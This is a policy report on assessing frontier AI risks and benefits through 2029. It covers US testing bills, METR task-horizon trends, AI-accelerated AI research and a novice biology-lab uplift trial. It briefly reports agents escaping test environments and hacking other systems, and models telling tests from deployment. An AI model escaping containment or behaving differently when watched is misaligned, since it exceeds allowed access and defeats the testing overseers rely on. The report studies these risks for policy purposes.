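# Frontier AI over the Next Three Years: How a Policymaker Can Assess Risks and Opportunities under Uncertainty

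## The policymaker's problem and the three-year period

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, whereas older AI programs did one. The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude write text and software, answer scientific questions and, when a company sets them up as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments have to decide how to regulate these systems, and how far to rely on them, while developers are still changing them and well-informed people disagree about what they will do. A policymaker who decides in December 2026 can reasonably compare policies by how each will look by the end of 2029. Those three years are her planning period.

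The US Congress is now considering whether to require someone outside the company to test a frontier model before its release, and this decision involves most of the policymaker's difficulty. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published the outline of a SAFE AI Act. It includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the plan with two rivals, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent verification organisations, and MONITOR would also require developers to obtain approval before each release.

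The federal arrangement is voluntary for now. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September and have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

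Supporters of compulsory testing point to other industries. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that drug companies must run clinical trials under Food and Drug Administration rules, while most of the people able to evaluate a frontier model work for the laboratories that build them. The practical objection is that some of the methods needed for testing do not yet exist. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology found this problem with the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in a blueprint for a federal framework.

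Both can be right. To choose, the policymaker would want to know how likely a serious harm is without the test, how much of that harm the test would catch, and how much the delay would reduce the benefits of useful applications. Nobody can give her estimates of these that the other parties to the debate would accept.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A risk is a possible harm described by its likelihood and severity. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, use "uncertainty" only for cases in which nobody can reliably estimate one or both. In their example, researchers may know that advanced AI can help with certain cyberattacks but be unable to estimate how much more frequent or severe attacks will become across an economy.

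Draft legislation shows how unevenly the knowledge is spread. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has proposed a bill under which the government could block a model only for a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill sets numerical thresholds for severity but defines likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "imminent", terms a federal judge would have to interpret in a particular case.

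Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or how to value the outcomes. The American debate has all of these disagreements at once:

- **Probabilities.** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, a figure that appears in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. President Trump, by CNA's account, has dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces".
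- **Causal model.** Amodei wants to slow development, yet he thinks a full pause would be infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. Rep. Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, thinks slowing down is insufficient. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives both positions.
- **Values.** Some participants care most about keeping ahead of China, others about avoiding a small chance of catastrophe, and others about jobs or the stock market.

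More testing can narrow a disagreement about probabilities, but it cannot establish how much a lead over China is worth. While such disagreements remain, a policymaker who writes down a single agreed probability has usually just adopted one side's view.

### Classes of risk and benefit

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely shared inventory of the possible harms, written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes.

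Malicious use covers people who set out to do harm with AI. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers, for example, already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. Malfunctions are failures that the user did not intend, such as a system that fabricates information or gives misleading advice. Agents raise the stakes, because an agent can act on its error before a human has a chance to step in. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society, even where each system works as its maker intended. Here the example is the labour market: the early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, with some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. (The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, and readers of both texts can easily talk past each other.)

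Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited the inventory to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had included. The omission does not indicate how large those problems are.

They also give the benefits much less space than the harms, by design. They list healthcare, scientific research and education as fields where people already use the systems to good effect, and software development and legal services as industries that AI is reshaping. A policymaker has to hold claims about these benefits to the same standard of evidence as claims about harms. If a testing rule delays a useful medical system by three months, the patients it would have helped lose that benefit, and she needs evidence of the size of the loss just as she needs evidence about attacks. Neither a successful demonstration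 in a hospital nor an alarming one in a laboratory is enough evidence on its own.

### The chain from capability to outcome

Much confusion in this field comes from predicting what will happen in the world directly from what a model can do. There are several steps between the two, and evidence about one step is often not evidence about the others.

*Capability* is what a model can do when someone tries to get it to. *Access* is who can use the model and on what terms. *Use* is what those people do with it and how often. *Exposure* is the people, organisations and machines that this use can affect. *Safeguards* are whatever stops or limits the effect, from a model's refusal to a bank's fraud checks. The *outcome* is the resulting harm or benefit.

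Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, the flaws through which attackers break into computers. That finding concerns capability, while their evidence on criminal and state-associated groups concerns access and use. To estimate the damage, one would also need to know how many organisations run the flawed software and how quickly they repair it. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first, so the capability could also lead to a benefit. Bengio and colleagues judged that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

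A little arithmetic makes the structure plain. For a single route to harm, the probability is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier links hold:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(access) × P(use) × P(exposure) × P(safeguards fail)

As an invented example, suppose the factors are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 3.6%. If a new test makes the capability certain, the product rises only to 4.0%. If the safeguards fail twice as often as expected, it rises to 7.2%. Once everybody accepts that a capability exists, demonstrating it again adds very little, and the money would be better spent on studying the less well-understood factors.

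The product can also never exceed its smallest factor. Finding that one link is missing therefore closes that route, provided the finding is sound. If a link is found to be present, the product could still be almost anywhere between zero and one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Test scores often seem to overstate how useful a system is in real work. Tests could also miss a dangerous capability, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment.

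Policymakers need to consider access carefully when deciding when models must be tested, because a model's developers have access to it first. Jacobs complains of models that break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems, which can happen before any release. A rule that applies only from public release would miss such cases. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE plan would have evaluators also test models before internal deployment. Open-weight models give the widest access, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Users can more easily remove the safeguards from these models, and nobody can recall them after release, so a mistake about access is permanent.

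The chain works the same way for benefits. Régis and colleagues quote OECD figures showing that the share of firms that had adopted AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, and that a third of individuals across OECD countries used generative AI in 2025. These figures measure use. A finance minister cannot tell from them whether the firms produced more, or whether frontier models in particular contributed to any increase.

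### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early may entrench poor measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to harm.

A testing requirement can come too early or too late. If a legislature orders an audit before anyone knows how to perform one, the audit may be a ritual, and government approval could make it reassure people more than it should. Writing numbers into statute causes similar trouble. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing for any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition,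 but only a joint resolution of Congress could bring it into force. The models that are "most capable at a given time" keep changing, and a fixed count of operations is a poor way to identify them if developers learn to get more from less computing.

Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence of a severe harm may get it only when the harm occurs. The comparison with clinical trials is weaker here than it looks. In a drug trial, researchers observe outcomes in a limited number of patients before the drug goes on general sale. Pre-release tests of an AI model mostly measure its capabilities and some of its safeguards, and no equivalent trial exists for an economy's exposure to cyberattack. Waiting for evidence as strong as a clinical trial's would therefore mean waiting until after wide deployment.

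Some early measures ease the dilemma by producing the missing evidence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents to the government (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). These duties have costs, but they commit the state to much less than a power to block releases does, and they would help a later Congress judge whether it needs that power. They would do little against a severe harm that occurred before then, which is why some lawmakers also want an emergency power.

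### What three years changes

AI capabilities can change a lot in three years. Bengio and colleagues note that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, about three years before they wrote, leading systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine or write working software from a simple prompt, but that they could do both by the time of writing. Several generations of models will probably be released between now and the end of 2029, so a test result from December 2026 describes a product that few people may still be using halfway through the planning period.

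Evidence becomes outdated at the same rate. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were publishing an interim update because an annual report could no longer keep up. Their 2026 edition draws on work published before December 2025. A policymaker who opens it today is reading evidence that is at least a year old, about models that are even older.

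Legislation, construction and training move more slowly. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE plan's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow, half of the planning period would be over by then. A large power plant commonly takes several years from application to first electricity, and an electrician's apprenticeship takes about four. If either is approved in 2027, the benefits will arrive at the very end of the planning period or after it. Because the costs fall within the three years and most of the benefits come later, counting only those three years will make such investments look worse than they are.

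Harms can also outlast the three-year period, and some policies are harder to end than others. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft bill from June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. A decision to permit the release of a model's weights in 2028 would have no such end date, because the weights would still be available in 2035. For each option, the policymaker therefore needs to record the effects expected after 2029 separately from the three-year result.

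### Converting a probability to three years

Published probabilities rarely come with the right period attached. A forecaster may give a catastrophe a 10% chance over five years when the policymaker needs a figure for three. The conversion starts from the chance that the event does *not* happen. With a constant rate of danger, the chance of getting through five years is 0.90, and the chance of getting through any single year is the fifth root of that, about 0.979. Three such years in a row give 0.939, so the chance of the event within three years is about 6%:

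P(3 years) = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(3/5) ≈ 0.061

A probability p over T years becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T) over t years. Multiplying 10% by three fifths gives almost the same answer here because the probability is small. This simple scaling fails for large probabilities. For example, 80% over five years is about 62% over three, but simple scaling would give 48%.

A constant rate is a strong assumption for a technology that changes this fast. Statisticians model a changing risk with the *hazard*, the rate at which an event occurs at each moment, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added across years. A 10% chance over five years corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(0.90), or about 0.105, and the chance over the first three years depends on how much of that total falls within them. If the hazard doubles every year, the five years have weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16,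 so the first three account for 7 parts out of 31.

| How the hazard moves | Share falling in the first three years | Probability over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 28/31 | 9.1% |
| Stays constant | 3/5 | 6.1% |
| Doubles each year | 7/31 | 2.4% |

The same forecast is thus consistent with anything from 2% to 9%, depending on an assumption the forecaster may never have stated. Even the low figure offers little reassurance. If the risk doubles each year, over three quarters of the five-year total falls in the two years just after the planning period, and a government that wants protection in those years may have to start building it now.

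The starting date matters too. If the forecaster made the estimate in December 2025, the planning period roughly covers the forecast's second, third and fourth years, with weights of 2, 4 and 8. Even if the forecast hasn't changed, the doubling case then yields 4.6%, given that nothing happened in the first year. This is about twice the figure in the table.

All of this applies to an event that either happens within the period or does not. For harms that already occur every day, such as scams written with AI, the policymaker needs the number of cases per year, the loss per case and whether each is rising or falling, rather than a probability.

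### Four questions for any piece of evidence

Before using a number in a decision, a policymaker should ask what the researchers measured, on which models, how long ago, and which link in the chain the measurement covers.

These questions are fairly easy to answer for the competition result described earlier. The organisers measured the share of known vulnerabilities that one agent found, and the result is a measure of capability from before December 2025. The OECD's adoption figure is a measure of use. It covers firms that use AI of any kind, so the question about models has no useful answer.

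A source's age can matter more than anything else about it. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", by which they mean systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Ten months later, Régis and colleagues opened their article with agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google that had escaped their testing environments. Such an escape does not by itself meet the definition, since the developer may well regain control. But the earlier judgement was about systems that developers have since replaced, so a policymaker would be wrong to quote it in December 2026 as a description of today's models.

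## Capability trends and how far they can be extended

Evidence about a single model becomes outdated within months, so forecasters often look at the trend in capabilities across successive models instead. If new models keep following the trend, a policymaker can say something about the capabilities of models in 2028 and 2029. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies do give it model access and usage credits, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

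*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's task horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a task horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success, and the task horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

### How METR measures a task horizon

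METR starts with people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates. It then sets up the model as an agent with tools, runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, and checks the runs for cheating. Finally it fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

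P(success on a task of length L) = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)^b)

where H₅₀ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% task horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which works out as H₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/b).

The measured time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first measured the model, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a b of about 0.58. Extending the same curve to 99% success would give a horizon of seven seconds, but this estimate is unreliable because METR has too few very short tasks to measure success at that level. A minister who hears "five hours" ought to know that it refers to a 50% success rate.

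A task horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A set of a thousand one-hour maths problems still counts as a one-hour task, since a manager could share them out among a thousand people. The human times come from competent newcomers who lack an employee's background knowledge, so they probably overstate how long the work would take in a real job. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and drawn from METR's own peers. This casts doubt on the absolute lengths more than on the growth rate, since inflating every human time by the same factor would leave the doubling time unchanged.

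### The series up to November 2026

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series in round figures up to Opus 4.6. The last two rows come from METR's May and November updates.

| Model | Released | Task horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
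| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to locate the point where it starts failing, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had few very long tasks and that the human times for those were more often guesses. The estimate thus depends on a handful of results. METR therefore added a warning to its chart in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

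Changes to the suite also affect the estimates. GPT-5's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version and about 3 hours on the second. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models when it introduced the second version in January, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. The table is consistent with that rate, showing that the task horizon grew about thirteenfold in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or one doubling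 every three and a half months. However, the starting point for any projection is much less certain than "one working week" suggests.

### Extending the line by 36 months

If the doubling time stays constant at d months, the task horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is today's value. Over the planning period t is about 36. The table below starts from one working week in December 2026 and counts 50 working weeks to a year.

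| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 36 months | One week becomes | Passes one working year in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 35 times | 35 weeks | early 2030 |
| 4 months | the faster pace since 2024 | 512 times | 10 years | autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months | the November 2026 update | 1,024 times | 20 years | summer 2028 |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 fit to models since 2024 | about 5,100 times | 100 years | spring 2028 |

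All four rates are reasonable readings of the same series of measurements, but their projections differ by a factor of 145. They are nearly useless for forecasting what a model will do in December 2029. Nobody knows what a self-contained software task that takes one hundred years would be, and no one could time a human on it.

The last column is more helpful because its dates for when models pass the one-year mark differ by only about two years, while the projected lengths differ by a factor of 145. An error in the starting value shifts the date even less. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12, which is 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at the four-month rate. So a policymaker should ask when the trend might reach a level that would change her policy, and whether she could be ready by the earliest of those dates. On these figures, it is reasonable to plan for agents that can attempt year-long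 software projects in 2028. A plan that rules them out before 2030 assumes that progress will return to the slowest rate in the table.

METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, but rejected it because the data contained no sign of levelling. That is a fair reason for leaving it out of the fit, but it doesn't show that the trend will still be exponential in 2029. On the early part of an S-curve, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, so the data cannot rule out an S-curve.

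Recent extrapolations have mostly been too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest task horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a larger error on problems that a model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 40 minutes.

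### Other measures of the same progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, by Epoch's estimate. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% task horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points.

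The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reached a similar figure in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimating that METR's 80% task horizon doubles every 4.2 months. On the institute's own cyber tasks, the models of spring 2026 performed above the earlier trend.

The three estimates near four months overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The institute's figure of 4.2 months comes from METR's data, and Naam's rule is based on the models in METR's sample. All three also rely on tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models in 2024, but cautioned that it may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to verify. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and is rewarded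 for success. This works best where success is easy to check, which is also where the benchmarks measure progress.

Hard benchmarks also become outdated quickly. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to a corrected set of 43, but these corrections could not account for most of the rise. Fourteen months is well under half of the three-year planning period, so a benchmark named in a statute would become outdated as badly as a fixed count of computing operations.

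### Reasons to expect a slowdown

The formula assumes that whatever has driven progress will keep growing at the same pace. Developers need data, chips, electricity and money, and each could run short.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, gives the most specific argument for a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending. A company that spends 2% of its computing budget on reinforcement learning can easily increase that amount tenfold. Once the share reaches half, giving it the rest of the budget can only double it, and after that it can grow no faster than the budget. The logic is sound, but November's doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so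 the slowdown had not appeared by autumn 2026, though it could still come in 2027.

Data constrains progress less evenly across kinds of work. Programmers can write large numbers of coding tasks with checkable answers, and models can generate their own attempts at them. Choosing a good research direction has no comparable check, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. A data shortage would therefore probably appear first as a widening gap in AI performance between kinds of work, while scores on the headline benchmarks kept rising.

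Chips and power have long lead times. A data centre that will train a model for release in 2029 needs a site, a grid connection and chip orders well before then. Governments can therefore observe this constraint more easily than the others. By counting contracts and connection requests in 2027, they can roughly estimate the computing capacity developers will have two years later.

Revenue growth at frontier AI companies has so far accelerated, providing more money for computation. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that these companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8 times in early 2026. But if revenue grew eightfold each year for three years, it would multiply by 512. An industry that started at $100 billion a year would reach $51 trillion, nearly half of the world's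 present output. Revenue growth therefore has to slow sharply within the planning period. If capability depends on rising spending, its growth should slow too, unless researchers find cheaper ways to make progress.

METR examined Anthropic from the inside this autumn and found no evidence that algorithms, computation or data would be a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. The case for a slowdown from scarce inputs is therefore weak for 2027 but gets stronger towards 2029.

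### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI models now help build their successors. A better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, though they usually reserve the term for the stage when AI systems need little or no human help.

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic is the best outside evidence. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate since October 2025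 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that share very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. METR noted that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both their finding and METR's can be true, since a company can pay for more experiments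 and staff without scaling up its training runs any faster than before, but theirs does make 80% look high.

The doubling shows up clearly only when three unreleased models are included, so anyone who relies on public data could miss it. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone would be consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one, by which point it plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place. METR's central estimate is right at that threshold.

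Staff surveys deserve little weight here. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, as it had an earlier survey. In May, METR (2026) criticised that survey's small sample and framing, and noted that it is generally difficult to get calibrated answers to such questions. Even if the new figure were correct for individuals, it would not apply to the company as a whole. If AI makes 55% of the necessary work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half of what it was, so the company moves only about twice as fast.

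OpenAI's records show where such bottlenecks might lie. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve the models. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of that rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over, rather than better models. The company's staff still credited people with most of the central ideas behind its latest models. Even so, OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

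Cost also limits the feedback. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October, up 62% in a month. METR compared how much improvement agents and humans deliver for the same budget in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents delivered more only below a certain budget, which METR estimated at between $0 and $3,300 for six models. Developers have since replaced the strongest models in the test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

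A change in the doubling time alters the projection a great deal. Suppose the task horizon is one working week at the start of 2027 and doubles every four months that year. If inputs then become scarcer and the doubling time lengthens to eight months, the horizon grows 64-fold by the end of 2029, passing a working year that autumn. If AI research assistance instead cuts the doubling time to two months, the horizon grows about 33,000-fold and passes a working year in spring 2028. Both dates fall inside the planning period, so a policymaker can start work on policies for such systems without first settling the argument about recursive self-improvement, but she does need to determine how long those policies will take.

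### What the trends leave out

The trends described so far measure capability on tidy tasks, mostly at a 50% success rate. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. He is right that 50% is a low standard, but METR finds that the length of tasks models can complete at 80% success is growing at a similar rate. A stricter standard therefore delays the date when models can handle tasks of a given length, but does not rule it out. Opus 4.5's task horizon at 80% success was about a tenth of its horizon at 50%, a gap of three and a half doublings, or 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

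AI agents are still unreliable at everyday work. ShellBench, a benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. A person who must check every result may save little time.

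METR has itself listed ways in which its tasks are less messy than real work: a computer can score the answer, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes do lasting damage. Naam argues that the resulting gap in performance is huge. He calculates that in the companies' own work, the models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the benchmark trend implies. Part of the gap arises because tasks are measured by how long they take a person, and an insider who knows the code may finish in minutes what takes METR's newcomers hours. His more troubling claim is that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the dates in the projection above are too early for real research work, perhaps by years. However, this claim rests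 on only five months of data from one company, which Naam had to adjust for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

Tests of judgement support his general point. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch's office. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

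A longer task horizon does not by itself bring adoption. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* makes this point about the task-horizon record that Claude Mythos Preview set in May. A firm has to trust the system and answer for the system's mistakes, so low reliability seriously slows the benefits of AI.

Unreliability hardly limits some harms. A hospital needs an agent that gets nearly every case right, while a criminal may need only one success. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker can easily make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. Real attackers do worse, because failed attempts alert the defenders and a model often fails the same task every time. Still, because attackers can tolerate more failures, a policymaker should use METR's 80% line or higher to assess promised savings in a public service,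 and the 50% line or lower to assess what a patient attacker could attempt.

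## Controlled tests and recorded incidents

Capability trends come from tasks that a computer can mark, and they do not show how much difference a model would make to a beginner in a laboratory, an intruder in a company's network or a campaigner trying to change someone's mind. Researchers can study this with controlled tests, in which they set the conditions, count every attempt and, in the best designs, compare the results with what people achieve without AI. Incidents happen in the real world, where every step between capability and outcome has to work. But they have no comparison group, and usually nobody knows how many similar occasions passed without an incident.

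### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies rank the misuse of biology among the most serious risks of frontier AI. The important measure for policy is uplift, which is how much AI access improves a person's performance at a task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that repeats what a beginner could find on YouTube provides no uplift. Most of the public evidence used to come from written questions and planning exercises, which do not test whether people can do the hands-on work.

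*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

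The researchers had decided in advance that their main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%). The headline result therefore depends on nine people. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8%, above the internet group's 6.6%, and newspapers could have reported the opposite finding.

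Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had little power to detect a difference. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task unaided, an estimated 28% would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15% to 52%. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a large gain. Under this model, the probability that AI helped at all was about 86%.

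Partial progress also favoured the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged that some systems were bringing higher-level laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The step-by-step data fit that judgement better than the main outcome does, though people can get further through a procedure without completing it.

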